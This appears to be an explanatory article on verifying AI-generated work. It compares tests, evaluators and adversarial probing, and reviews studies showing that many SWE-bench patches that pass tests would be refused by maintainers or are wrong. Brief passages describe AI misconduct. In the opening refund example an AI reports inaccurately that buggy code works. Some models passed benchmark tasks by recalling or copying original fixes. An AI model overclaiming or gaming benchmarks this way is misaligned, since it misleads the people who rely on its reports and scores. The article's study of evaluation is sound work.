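# Choosing between tests, evaluators and adversarial probing when checking AI-generated work

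## Three ways to check a claim about AI-generated work

AI systems now write software patches, whole programs, mathematical proofs, research papers and answers to medical questions. Somebody has to decide whether to rely on each piece of work, or *artefact*, usually without redoing it. Software engineers faced this problem with human-written code long before language models existed, and they worked out much of the relevant theory.

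You can check a claim about AI-generated work by running a test, asking a person or a model to judge the work, or trying hard to break it. Which check to use depends more on the exact claim than on the kind of work.

### One function, four claims

Suppose a shop asks an AI system for a function that handles refunds. The *specification*, meaning the written statement of what the artefact is supposed to do, is a single sentence: a refund above $500 needs a manager's approval. Back comes this:

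```python
def refund(amount, manager_approved):
    if int(amount) > 500 and not manager_approved:
        return "refused"
    return "paid"
```

The function rejects a payment if the amount is over 500 and no manager has approved it; otherwise it pays. The AI system adds in a note that the function works.

"It works" bundles together several claims, and a *claim* here is one statement about the artefact that can be true or false, or better or worse supported. At least four are in the bundle:

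- A request for $600 without approval returns "refused".
- No unapproved refund above $500 can ever go through.
- The code is readable.
- The rule is the one the business wanted.

Running the function once confirms the $600 claim. The claim that no unapproved refund above $500 can ever go through is false, because the `int` in the second line drops the cents. The function treats a refund of $500.99 as $500 and pays it without approval. Most people would find the code readable, which may be part of why a reviewer would miss this. The code also can't show what the business wanted. Perhaps the owner meant $500 per customer, but the rule as written lets a clerk pay one customer $1,200 in three refunds of $400 without asking a manager.

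### Tests, evaluators and probing

A *code-based test* is a program that runs or inspects the artefact and returns the same pass or fail verdict under the same conditions. An *evaluator* is a person or a model that judges the artefact, with or without a *rubric*, a written list of criteria, often with points attached. *Adversarial probing* is a deliberate search for an input, a case or an argument that shows a claim to be false. If the claim is general, the search is for a *counterexample*, a single case that refutes it.

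*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a 2026 engineering post by the AI company Anthropic, compares the options for people who build and test AI agents. It calls anything that scores an agent's work a "grader".

| Grader | Typical methods | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code-based | String matching, pass/fail tests, inspection of the code without running it, checks on the final state of a database | Fast, cheap, objective, reproducible, easy to debug | Brittle when valid work departs from the expected pattern; little nuance |
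| Model-based | Scoring against a rubric, comparing two answers, comparing with a reference, polling several judges | Flexible, scalable, copes with open-ended work | Verdicts vary between runs; costs more than code; needs calibration against people |
| Human | Expert review, crowdsourcing, spot checks | The quality standard that model graders aim to match | Slow and expensive; experts are scarce |

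Adversarial probing has no row in this table, though evaluators have two, because Anthropic sorted graders by who or what gives the verdict. Probing is a way of choosing which cases to judge. A prober who tries $500.99 still needs a way to tell that the payment is wrong, and a one-line test is enough for that.

The post also includes a refund example, in which an agent deals with a frustrated customer. Code checks that the ticket was resolved, the refund went through, the agent verified the customer's identity and the amount was at most $100. A model with a rubric judges whether the agent showed empathy, explained the outcome clearly and relied on the shop's actual policy. Anthropic recommends using code-based graders where possible, models where necessary or where flexibility helps, and people sparingly, for further validation. This seems like sound advice about cost, but it is less helpful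 for a claim like "no unapproved refund can *ever* go through", because code can grade any single case perfectly and the difficulty is the number of cases.

### The oracle problem

A test has to contain, or have access to, the right answer. Testers call whatever supplies that answer the *oracle*. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define the oracle problem as the difficulty of telling correct from incorrect behaviour for a given input. They point out that decades of progress in generating test inputs automatically did nothing to solve it. For example, a laptop can run the refund function on a million amounts even if nobody has worked out the correct result for each.

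The survey sorts 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 by where the oracle comes from. The largest group, 317, takes it from a formal specification. For the refund function, that would be a line such as "if amount > 500 and not approved, the result must be refused". Another 245 derive it from some other existing source, such as an earlier version of the program, or from a relation that should hold between runs. For example, raising the amount should never turn a refusal into a payment. The faulty function satisfies this relation, so this oracle would miss the fault. A further 76 rely on signs of trouble that need no specification, such as a crash. The remaining 56 cover what to do when no automatic oracle exists and a person has to judge the output.

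Barr and colleagues also define an ideal oracle, the "ground truth", which always gives the right answer, and they concede that nobody can know it except in trivial cases. They call a real oracle sound if it never accepts work that is wrong (a *false pass*), and complete if it never rejects work that is right (a *false fail*). In general, no oracle is both. A test suite that tries the refund function without approval at $400, $500, $501 and $600 gives it a false pass, even though the suite tests the boundary. A checker that compares strings and rejects "0.5" because the answer key reads "1/2" gives a false fail.

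Kaner concludes in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* that oracles are heuristics, which help people make decisions but sometimes lead them to wrong ones.

### How the form of a claim points to a check

A claim about a named case is easy to check if the oracle is clear, because it only requires running the case. Some claims about many inputs are just as easy to check because they come with a witness, an example that anyone can verify. "Some unapproved refund above $500 goes through" covers an enormous range of inputs, and finding an example may take real effort, but anyone given the figure $500.99 can confirm the claim in one run. Similarly, two factors greater than 1 prove that a large number is not prime, and checking them takes one multiplication.

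By contrast, one counterexample refutes a general claim, and successes confirm it only if they cover every case. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing can be used to show the presence of bugs, "but never to show their ...". His example was a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. Trying all 2^54 possible pairs, roughly 18 million billion, would take more than 10,000 years at some tens of microseconds each. The circuit would perform only a negligible fraction of those multiplications in its working life, but nobody knows in advance which ones, so its users need every one to be right.

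Dijkstra's line is too strong if taken literally. Hillel Wayne, in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, lists the exceptions. A function may have few enough inputs to try them all. People may care only about a bounded range, such as dates within 10,000 years of today. Or a tester may be able to prove that all inputs in some class behave alike, so one test per class is enough. *Inexactness and Correction of Floating-Point Reciprocal, Division and Square Root* (2024) reports an exhaustive test of every single-precision number strictly between 1 and 2 (about 8.4 million), with up to eight sizes of starting error for each. Every result was correctly rounded.

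The refund function is closer to that case than to the multiplier. Amounts in whole cents from zero to $10,000, with and without approval, make about two million combinations. A loop over all of them takes seconds and finds exactly 99 failures, from $500.01 to $500.99. Testing one amount from each class is riskier. A tester who wrongly assumes that all unapproved amounts above $500 behave alike, and therefore tries only $600, will miss all 99. Even the full loop covers only the inputs somebody thought to list. It leaves out a refund of $12,000, an amount in yen, and a manager who withdraws approval between the check and the payment.

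When it is impossible to check every case, the only other way to confirm a general claim is formal proof, which establishes that a program meets its specification on every input the specification covers. Wayne stresses that a proof shows nothing more than this. His own specification for a small function on lists was wrong for one kind of list, and he noticed the error only while checking his article.

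So somebody has to judge the specification, and that judgement belongs with the evaluative claims. No program can settle whether work is "readable", "well explained" or "what the owner wanted". A program can measure line length or nesting depth, but those are proxies for readability, and code can score well on them and still be very hard to read. The gap matters in practice, since maintainers of real software projects reject many patches that pass every test. A useful standard for such judgements, suggested by Anthropic, is that two experts working separately should reach the same verdict. If they don't, the criteria need more work before anyone counts the scores.

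In one of Anthropic's own examples, its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy during a flight-booking task, and this served the customer better than the expected solution. The grader marked it as a failure. Anthropic considers the model's answer better, but an airline might well disagree. Whether this was a false fail depends on the purpose of the policy, which can't be determined from the test or the transcript.

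Probing is still useful here, because a concrete scenario can be a counterexample to "this is the rule you wanted". The shop's owner will probably approve the specification without much thought if asked to review it, but will answer a specific question, such as whether a clerk should be able to make three refunds of $400 to the same customer.

### The procedure, in order

1. **Split the claim.** Keep going until each part could be false while the others are true. Dijkstra gives a reason to take the number of parts seriously: if each of N components is correct with probability p, the whole is correct with probability of something like p^N, so twenty parts at 95% each come to about 36%. It also pays to keep the verdicts apart. OpenAI's *Graders*, the documentation for a grading service that the company is now retiring, has an example that checks a name loosely and an email address exactly,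 then averages the two. A score of 0.5 can then mean a perfect name with the wrong address or the right address with a hopeless name.

2. **Ask whether a program can compute the right verdict.** The word "right" matters. A text-similarity score is perfectly reproducible, and it measures closeness to a reference answer, which a false statement can achieve by leaving out the word "not". If a program really can compute the verdict, write the test.

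3. **Ask whether the claim covers more cases than anyone can run.** If it doesn't, run them all. If it does, a sample of passing cases is evidence of limited weight, and somebody should go looking for a counterexample. When a failure would be costly enough, it may be worth attempting a proof.

4. **Ask whether the terms of the claim need judgement.** If so, use an evaluator with a written rubric, and take questions about the specification to whoever wanted the artefact in the first place.

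5. **Check the checker.** Try it on work whose quality is already known, and find out how often it is wrong in each direction.

A claim can get a "yes" at more than one step. A program can check any single case of "No unapproved refund above $500 can ever go through", but with real databases and simultaneous requests there are far too many cases to test them all. That claim needs both tests and probing. Running the quick mechanical checks first also keeps evaluators from reviewing work that a test would have rejected.

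### What a clean run of random tests is worth

A sample of passing cases is limited evidence (step 3), and a short calculation shows how limited. If a program fails on a fraction p of inputs and a tester draws n inputs independently at random, all n tests pass with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For p = 0.001 and n = 300 this is about 26%, so a program that fails on one input in a thousand will pass all 300 tests about three times out of four. For a 95% chance of seeing a failure, the tester needs about 3,000 tests.

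The same formula gives an upper bound on the failure rate when no test fails. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately 3/n. After 300 tests without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, and after 3,000, that it is below 0.1%.

All of this assumes that the tests are drawn independently from the same distribution as actual use. In *Release Testing for Probable Correctness*, Dick Hamlet (1985) argued that this assumption often fails for software. In his example, 45 clean tests give 90% confidence that at least 95% of uses will succeed. He objected that 45 tests seems far too few and that the calculation ignores the size of the program. Inputs picked uniformly at random can look nothing like real ones. Actual radar signals, for example, have a structure that almost all possible signals lack. A large program may also be mostly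 special cases, so good behaviour in one part is no evidence of good behaviour in another. Hamlet reports it as common experience that software passes stringent tests, in conditions as close to real operation as possible, and then fails badly on live data.

The refund function has a milder form of the same problem. If tests draw amounts uniformly from the cents between zero and $10,000 and set approval by a coin flip, the failure rate is about 0.00005, and 300 tests would have about a 1.5% chance of finding the fault. But if the shop's best-selling camera costs $500.95, the failure rate in real use is much higher, and a bound calculated from uniform draws doesn't apply to it. No bound of this kind applies to a clerk who has noticed the gap and sends every refund through at $500.99, because the clerk isn't choosing amounts at random.

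Hamlet advises sampling separately from any region of the inputs that random draws are likely to miss. A prober goes further and reads the code to choose the region. Someone who questions the `int` in the second line will try $500.01 and find the bug with one test.

### How far to trust an evaluator's yes

Suppose an evaluator accepts 90% of right work and 20% of wrong work. The chance that accepted work is right also depends on how much of the incoming work was right, so these rates alone don't make the evaluator "90% reliable". Here is what happens to 1,000 artefacts in two situations.

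| | 60% of the work is right | 20% of the work is right |
|---|---|---|
| Right and accepted | 540 | 180 |
| Wrong and accepted (false passes) | 80 | 160 |
| Right and rejected (false fails) | 60 | 20 |
| Share of accepted work that is right | 87% | 53% |

The evaluator is the same in every column. Its approval is good evidence on easy tasks, but on hard tasks, where people presumably most want a second opinion, it is about as informative as a coin flip.

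Measured error rates can be worse. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic verifiers, reports a comparison on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A language model acting as verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. By the same arithmetic, accepted work is right 79% of the time in the easy situation and 38% in the hard one. A rule-based checker on the same problems rejected 10.4% of right answers but accepted no wrong ones, so its approval was trustworthy at any level of difficulty. This is a decent argument for asking whether a program can check the work before asking a language model to judge it.

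The pattern has exceptions. The survey found that when tests of generated code err, they mostly do so by accepting incorrect programs. One model-based verifier accepted only 2.0% of a set of artificially corrupted answers but rejected 39.2% of the correct ones. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of the errors depends more on what the checker tests and who built it than on its family.

The overall acceptance rate is also misleading. The evaluator in the table accepts 62% of the work when 60% is right, but that close match is mostly luck. When only 20% is right, it accepts 34%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends an old correction from medical screening. It subtracts the false-pass rate (the share of wrong work accepted) from the acceptance rate, then divides the result by the share of right work accepted minus the false-pass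 rate. In the hard situation, that is (0.34 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.20, the true share of right work.

### Checking the checker

The correction needs the two error rates, which can be estimated by having people label a sample of work and comparing the evaluator's verdicts with theirs. In one of Lee and colleagues' cases, about 200 labelled examples are enough to estimate the true share of correct work to within a range of ten percentage points, provided the evaluator has judged a very large number of items. For many projects, that labelling would take one person a few days.

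An evaluator's error rates depend on which model produced the work. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 verifying models with 15 generating models. The verifiers accepted right answers at a high rate throughout, but they caught far fewer of the wrong ones as the generating models got stronger. Stronger models make fewer surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, so the errors that remain are harder to spot. An evaluator calibrated on last year's model may therefore accept too many wrong answers from this year's.

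A small shift in a judge's accuracy between versions can reverse a comparison. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) gives the example of a judge that accepts 90% of correct outputs from the old version of a system but 87% from the new one, perhaps because it handles the new version's style less well. A real improvement of 2 percentage points then appears as a decline of a quarter of a point. Adding more test cases won't help, because the same distortion affects them all, but labelled samples from both versions will.

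Code-based tests need the same suspicion. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce the results of published research. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grading penalised "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness that made exact reproduction impossible. With fixes to the grading and software that constrained the model less, the score rose to 95%. The post doesn't separate the two effects, so the whole gap can't be attributed to false fails, but the original 42% doesn't seem to be a sound measure of the model's ability.

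An easy safeguard against this is to give every grader a reference solution, a piece of work known to be right, which it should pass. Every grader should also reject work known to be wrong. Even very crude examples can be useful, since some language-model judges will approve a response consisting of a single colon, according to studies that Gupta and Joshi collected. For graders that give scores instead of verdicts, OpenAI recommends checking that the grader puts several answers in the same order as experts did.

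Asking several evaluators and accepting only what all of them accept is a popular remedy, but it deserves less trust than it gets because evaluators' errors can be correlated. In *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, Han (2026) calculates the effect for a case where half the work is right and each evaluator accepts all of the right work and 30% of the wrong. One acceptance makes the work 77% likely to be right. Five make it 99.8% likely if the errors are independent, but only 95.3% if verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. After ten acceptances, the independent calculation predicts about six wrong answers among a million accepted, while the correlated one predicts 18 among a thousand. An error that has got past four evaluators is probably a kind that such evaluators tend to miss, so the fifth is unlikely to catch it.

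If some errors fool every model in a family every time, adding evaluators from that family can raise confidence in approved work only up to a limit. Han's formula puts that limit at 91% when half the work is right and a tenth of the errors are invisible to the family. These results come from a model and simulations, and the correlation between evaluators on a real panel has to be measured. In the one measurement that Gupta and Joshi cite, nine leading models used as judges provided only about as much information as two independent votes. Han recommends changing the source of evidence, for instance by using a different family of models or a tool that runs the work. For the refund function, that would mean testing every amount from $500.00 to $501.00 before asking a tenth model to read the code.

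## Bug fixes that pass the tests but are refused by maintainers

In an open-source project, a contributor proposes a change by sending a *pull request* with a short explanation. A *maintainer*, one of the people responsible for the project, then either merges it or asks for changes. The best-known benchmark for AI-written patches scores them with code-based tests alone. Researchers have since shown some of the same patches to maintainers, whose verdicts differed a lot from the test results.

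### How SWE-bench Verified grades a patch

SWE-bench dates from 2023 and contains 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. Each task starts from an *issue*, a bug report or request that somebody once resolved with a pull request. The AI system gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to write a patch without seeing the tests. The benchmark then applies the patch and runs two groups of tests, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains:

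- Tests in the first group fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix.
- Tests in the second group, the regression tests, pass on the old code and should still pass afterwards.

The patch counts as correct only if every test in both groups passes. For the refund function, the first group might check that a $500.99 refund without approval now returns "refused", and the second might check that a $400 refund still returns "paid".

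The original benchmark had many unclear issues and unfair tests. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers per task, and kept 500 that seemed sound as SWE-bench Verified.

A patch can pass the tests and still fail to fix the issue for other inputs, break code that the tests don't cover, or be something the maintainers don't want.

### What maintainers made of the same patches

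The most direct comparison is a March 2026 study by Whitfill, Wu, Becker and Rush at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. They recruited four active maintainers from three of the 12 projects: two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one from pytest (a testing tool). These three projects supply 95 of the 500 issues.

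The maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches from five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. METR's per-model counts add up to 265 patches that had passed the tests. The other 31 appear to be failed patches that METR included to check the tests. In the main analysis, a patch that failed the tests counted as refused.

METR also mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers knew some patches came from people, but not which ones. For each patch, they chose between merging it and requesting changes, gave a main reason for any refusal, and rated the patch's progress towards being mergeable.

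The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though all of them had previously been accepted into the project. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a model whose patches did as well as the human ones would score 100%. Test scores were on average 24.2 percentage points higher than the maintainers' acceptance rates after this adjustment, and 34.9 points higher without it.

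### How the 68% baseline changes the reading

These two gaps are enough to calculate the underlying averages. Let *g* be the percentage of issues for which a model's patch passes the tests, and *m* the percentage for which a maintainer would merge the patch.

1. The raw gap gives g − m = 34.9.
2. The human patches all pass the tests, so the adjustment leaves g alone and changes m to m/0.68. The adjusted gap gives g − m/0.68 = 24.2.
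3. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives m/0.68 − m = 10.7, so m is about 22.7 and g about 57.6.

Out of 100 issues, the average model passed the tests on about 58. Maintainers would have merged about 23 of those 58 patches and refused the other 35, or roughly 60%.

About 16 of the 35 refusals reflect a real difference between the AI patches and the human ones. If the 58 passing patches had been as good as the human ones, the maintainers would still have accepted only 68% of them, about 39, and refused the other 19. METR makes the same comparison on a different scale, dividing 22.7 by 0.68 to get 33.4, which means about 58% of the passing patches were up to the human standard and 42% were not. METR's summary is that "roughly half" would not be merged.

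Maintainers rated the human patches they refused as 90% of the way to being mergeable on average, and they put about 85% of them at 80% or higher. METR takes this as a sign that the last step to acceptance is partly subjective. Older research on repair programs found similar disagreement. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 35 professional developers judged 189 patches, with five judgements for each. All five agreed on only 118 patches (62%).

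METR also tried a more lenient standard, which counts a patch as a success if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. Model scores were again about half their test scores, so pickiness over the last few details can't explain the gap.

The baseline is also uncertain because it comes from 47 patches. The usual approximation gives it a 95% range of about 55% to 81%, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. Using the ends of that range in the calculation above gives an adjusted gap of 16 to 30 points, a wide range but clearly above zero.

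Dividing by 0.68 also assumes that maintainers sometimes refuse good patches but never merge bad ones. If they merged 10% of the bad ones by mistake, the medical screening correction from the previous section would apply. Maintainers merged about 39% of the patches that passed the tests, so the share up to the human standard would be (0.39 − 0.10) / (0.68 − 0.10), or about 50%, instead of 58%. Nobody has measured how often these maintainers merge bad patches, and 10% is only an illustration, but any such mistakes would make the models look better than they are.

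### Reasons for refusal, and the limits of the study

Maintainers could refuse a patch because it didn't resolve the issue or had bugs ("core functionality"), because it broke other code, or because it was verbose or ignored the project's standards ("code quality"). METR, quoted in The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, said a "meaningful chunk" of the refusals were for basic functional errors. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more functional faults in its passing patches. Claude 4 Opus got few more patches accepted than its predecessor, but many of its patches were only badly written, while its predecessor's had failed the tests. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's improvement was mostly in code quality, and GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic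 models in that area.

The gap appeared in all three projects, at 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each, so it is impossible to tell whether pytest's larger gap reflects the project's standards or that maintainer's own.

Several features of the set-up make the result hard to carry over to everyday work:

- Each model had one attempt. Human contributors usually get comments and revise, and METR thinks that better prompting or feedback could fix many of the problems.
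- The maintainers had no *continuous integration*, the software that runs a project's tests and style checks on every proposed change. METR told them that the patches had passed tests.
- The issues were old, and maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches.
- METR asked the maintainers to ignore the usual requirement that a patch come with its own tests, which favoured the models.
- The newest model was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from late 2025. The size of the gap for later models is unknown.

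The evidence that the gap is widening is much weaker than the evidence that it exists. Maintainers' acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the models that had been the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, so the true difference could easily be zero or negative. In scikit-learn, the trend was in the opposite direction.

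METR also converted the scores into time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a task takes a person when the model succeeds at tasks of that length half the time. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon was about 50 minutes by the tests and about 8 minutes by the maintainers' verdicts. Both figures involve some extrapolation because SWE-bench tasks don't vary much in length, but a forecast of how soon AI systems will take over software work would depend heavily on which figure it used.

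### Tests that reject valid patches

The errors discussed so far have been false passes. OpenAI looked for false fails in an audit, published in February 2026, of the 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported.

Auditors found serious flaws in the tests or description of at least 82 of the 138 problems they reviewed (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that the issue did not specify. One issue is a request for pylint, a tool that checks Python code, to use type hints when it draws diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a patch that solves the problem under any other name fails before the tests check its behaviour.

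In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that was missing from the description. For example, one task from sympy, a library for symbolic mathematics, describes only one of the three issues that the original pull request fixed, but its tests cover all three. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

A model can still pass such a task if it has memorized the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests use a parameter, `edit_only`, that the issue doesn't clearly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled the parameter from around that version of the software. Passing a task like this is weak evidence that the model could fix an unfamiliar bug.

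OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with longer tasks, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. An automatic filter first flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated those tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In a parallel review, engineers working five to a task judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall.

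A task counted as "broken" if its tests were too strict, its prompt left out requirements or was misleading, or its tests checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers gave low test coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. They put the other faults at about 25% and 23%, respectively. These last two figures fit fairly well with *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong that reports a separate audit of the whole set. It found 15 to 24% of the cases unsolvable because of ambiguity or overly narrow tests.

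The best models had reached 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro by the time of the audit. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, at least ten in every hundred must be broken tasks that a model passed anyway. Those passes may be due to weak tests, or to some models copying solutions from the projects' commit histories. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, such copying had already led the ranking service Artificial Analysis to drop the benchmark.

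### Why METR found only one valid patch among the failures

METR's maintainers also looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues. They would have merged a valid patch for only one of those issues (3.7%). This seems hard to reconcile with OpenAI's 59.4%, since both figures concern failures on the same benchmark.

Most of the difference probably comes from how the two groups chose their samples. OpenAI took problems that a strong model failed repeatedly, which favors problems with flawed tests because a model will keep failing a test that no reasonable solution can pass. METR's 31 patches came from a pilot and a later check. A patch could be included after a single failed attempt, and a model can fail once for many ordinary reasons. METR also says it didn't pick the patches at random. They came from only three projects, while OpenAI's examples of unfair tests come from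 pylint, sympy and the web framework Django, none of which were in METR's study.

The two groups were also counting different things. OpenAI's engineers judged whether a test *could* reject a correct solution, while METR's maintainers judged whether a particular patch that had failed the tests was good enough to merge. METR therefore doesn't count a false fail when a patch failed an unfair test but was also wrong, or when it was functionally correct but too untidy for a maintainer to accept.

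Neither figure applies to the whole benchmark. If the 82 flawed problems were the only ones among the 500, the rate would be 16.4%, but OpenAI's reviewers didn't look at the other 362. Even if the 27 cases were a random sample, finding one would be compatible with a true rate as high as 19%, so the two results may not conflict. Wu and colleagues similarly say of OpenAI's audit that a sample chosen for failures shows how tests go wrong, but that an estimate for the whole benchmark would need a representative sample.

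### Extra tests, and how many passes they overturn

Several groups have responded to weak tests in SWE-bench by writing more of them, using the human fix (the *reference patch*) to determine the expected output. If an AI patch and the reference patch behave differently on some input, one of them may be wrong.

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) first ran each project's full test suite on 877 passing patches from three AI tools. They found that 68 of the patches (7.8%) broke something that the project's developers had already written a test for.

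Their program PatchDiff then looked for subtler differences. It prompts a language model with both patches to write a test that passes with one and fails with the other. It runs each such test 20 times with each patch to discard tests whose results vary by chance. PatchDiff found a difference for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%), and 215 of those had passed all the developers' tests.

One of the AI patches addressed a bug in sympy that wrongly rejected ordinary points, with an error about imaginary coordinates, whenever a setting called `evaluate` was off. The patch skipped the check in that setting, so sympy accepted ordinary points but also accepted points that really did have imaginary coordinates. PatchDiff's test creates one of these imaginary points and expects an error.

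A difference doesn't always mean that a patch is wrong. The researchers inspected 77 of the 260 patches and judged 22 wrong and 4 right. For the other 51, the issue didn't contain enough information to decide. They estimate that about 11% of all the passing patches are wrong. That figure can be reconstructed by applying the 22/77 rate to all 260 patches, which gives about 74, and adding 23 patches that failed the developers' tests without showing up in PatchDiff's, for a total of 97 out of 877. The estimate counts every undecided patch as right. If all of them were wrong, the share would be 31%. Wang and colleagues put the resulting inflation of the tools' scores at 6.2 points in their summary and 6.4 in the body of the paper.

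In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to add tests to the existing ones, then checked by hand any case where the patches gave different results. One task was to make a curve-fitting function in the plotting library seaborn handle missing data. The original test had missing values in both x and y. An AI patch removed them from each list separately and then raised an error if the lists had different lengths, so it passed that test but failed when only x had a missing value. UTBoost found insufficient tests in 26 of the 500 tasks. Of the 584 patches that had passed those tests, 92 (15.7%) were wrong.

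The same study found that the code SWE-bench used to read test results from a text log sometimes mistook a comment for the name of a test. This fault is unrelated to the quality of the tests. Fixing it changed 79 patches on SWE-bench Verified from passes to failures.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) is the largest effort so far to strengthen these tests. It added tests for the lines of code that affect or depend on each fix. It then used a model to write plausible but wrong patches that still passed, and added tests to reject them. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth. Scores fell by a similar amount on a sample of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, so a benchmark can be hard for models and still have weak tests.

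| Check | Passing patches examined | Overturned |
|---|---|---|
| All of the developers' tests (Wang and colleagues) | 877, from three tools | 68 (7.8%) |
| PatchDiff plus inspection (Wang and colleagues) | The same 877 | About 11%, extrapolated from 77 inspected |
| UTBoost's added tests | 584, all on 26 tasks with known gaps | 92 (15.7%) |
| UTBoost's tests, rerun for the SWE-ABS study | 11,041, from 30 agents | 105 (1.0%) |
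| SWE-ABS | The same 11,041 | 2,184 (19.8%) |

The five figures in the right-hand column are not estimates of the same error rate. The 15.7%, though close to the 19.8%, covers only tasks where UTBoost had already found a gap. On the same 11,041 patches, one set of added tests overturned 20 times as many passes as the other. The number of bad patches found seems to depend heavily on how thoroughly someone checks.

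The number of rejections also depends on how strict the new tests are. The SWE-ABS researchers read their tests for all 500 tasks and found that in 53 of them the tests required some quirk of the reference patch, the same fault OpenAI had complained about. They repaired or removed those tests. Leaving out all 53 tasks reduces the rejections from 2,184 to 1,683, a rejection rate of 15.2%, so almost a quarter of the rejections come from tasks where the first version of the new tests was unfair. The repairs may well have been good, but 15% is probably the safer figure to quote.

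The researchers also sorted 100 rejected patches by cause and found that 47 had faulty logic and 35 were incomplete fixes. None of their named categories covers valid patches that the new tests wrongly rejected, so this breakdown can't show how often that happened.

Models still seem to be poor at writing tests that separate good patches from bad ones. Wu and colleagues report that on *SWEPatchTest* (2026), a benchmark for this skill, the best configuration wrote tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it on 59% of the 619 tasks. It did this and also sorted every sampled patch correctly on only 9% of tasks. Each benchmark's official tests determined which patches counted as correct, so some of the apparent mistakes may be due to flaws in those tests.

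### Which refusals a better test could have caught

Maintainers refuse patches for functional faults, damage to other code and poor quality. Tests are usually the right way to check for the first two. The seaborn and sympy patches both look reasonable to a reader, but a single well-chosen input for each shows that it is wrong. Running all of the developers' tests is an easy first step because it needs no new oracle, and it would have caught half of the 22 patches that Wang and colleagues judged wrong.

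Some complaints about quality are mechanical too. A program can enforce line lengths, naming rules and import order, and continuous integration normally does so before a maintainer looks at the code. METR's maintainers didn't have it, and a few of their refusals might never have happened in an ordinary review. Whether a patch is needlessly long, or solves the problem in a place where the next developer won't think to look, requires somebody who knows the project. (A language model can make such judgements as well, with biases that a later section covers.)

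The 51 undecided patches are harder to classify. One deals with an error that occurs when saving a figure to a file in the plotting library matplotlib. The AI patch drops the figure's link to its window when saving and leaves the link empty when the figure is loaded again, which is a common way to handle this. With the reference patch, the link still works after loading. A test can detect the difference, but the issue doesn't specify which behaviour is right. Someone has to decide that before a one-line test can enforce it.

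The password example in the SWE-ABS study is more borderline than the study suggests. The task is to make Django pass a database password through an environment variable, which has to be text. The reference patch converts the password to text first, but 25 AI patches don't, so they fail if the password is a number. SWE-ABS counts all 25 as wrong. That seems fair if people do put numeric passwords in their settings, but the judgement relies on the reference patch as the standard of correctness, and a maintainer might say that the password should have been text in the first place.

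METR's text doesn't break the refusals down by percentage, so any estimate of how many a test could prevent is rough. SWE-ABS overturned 15 to 20% of passing patches, while in METR's study about 42% fell short of the human standard. The two samples differ in models, projects and reviewers, but if they were comparable, stronger tests would account for somewhat under half of the shortfall, and judgement for the rest. Tests alone probably couldn't close the gap, given how many of the refusals for the later models were about quality.

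### What the review costs

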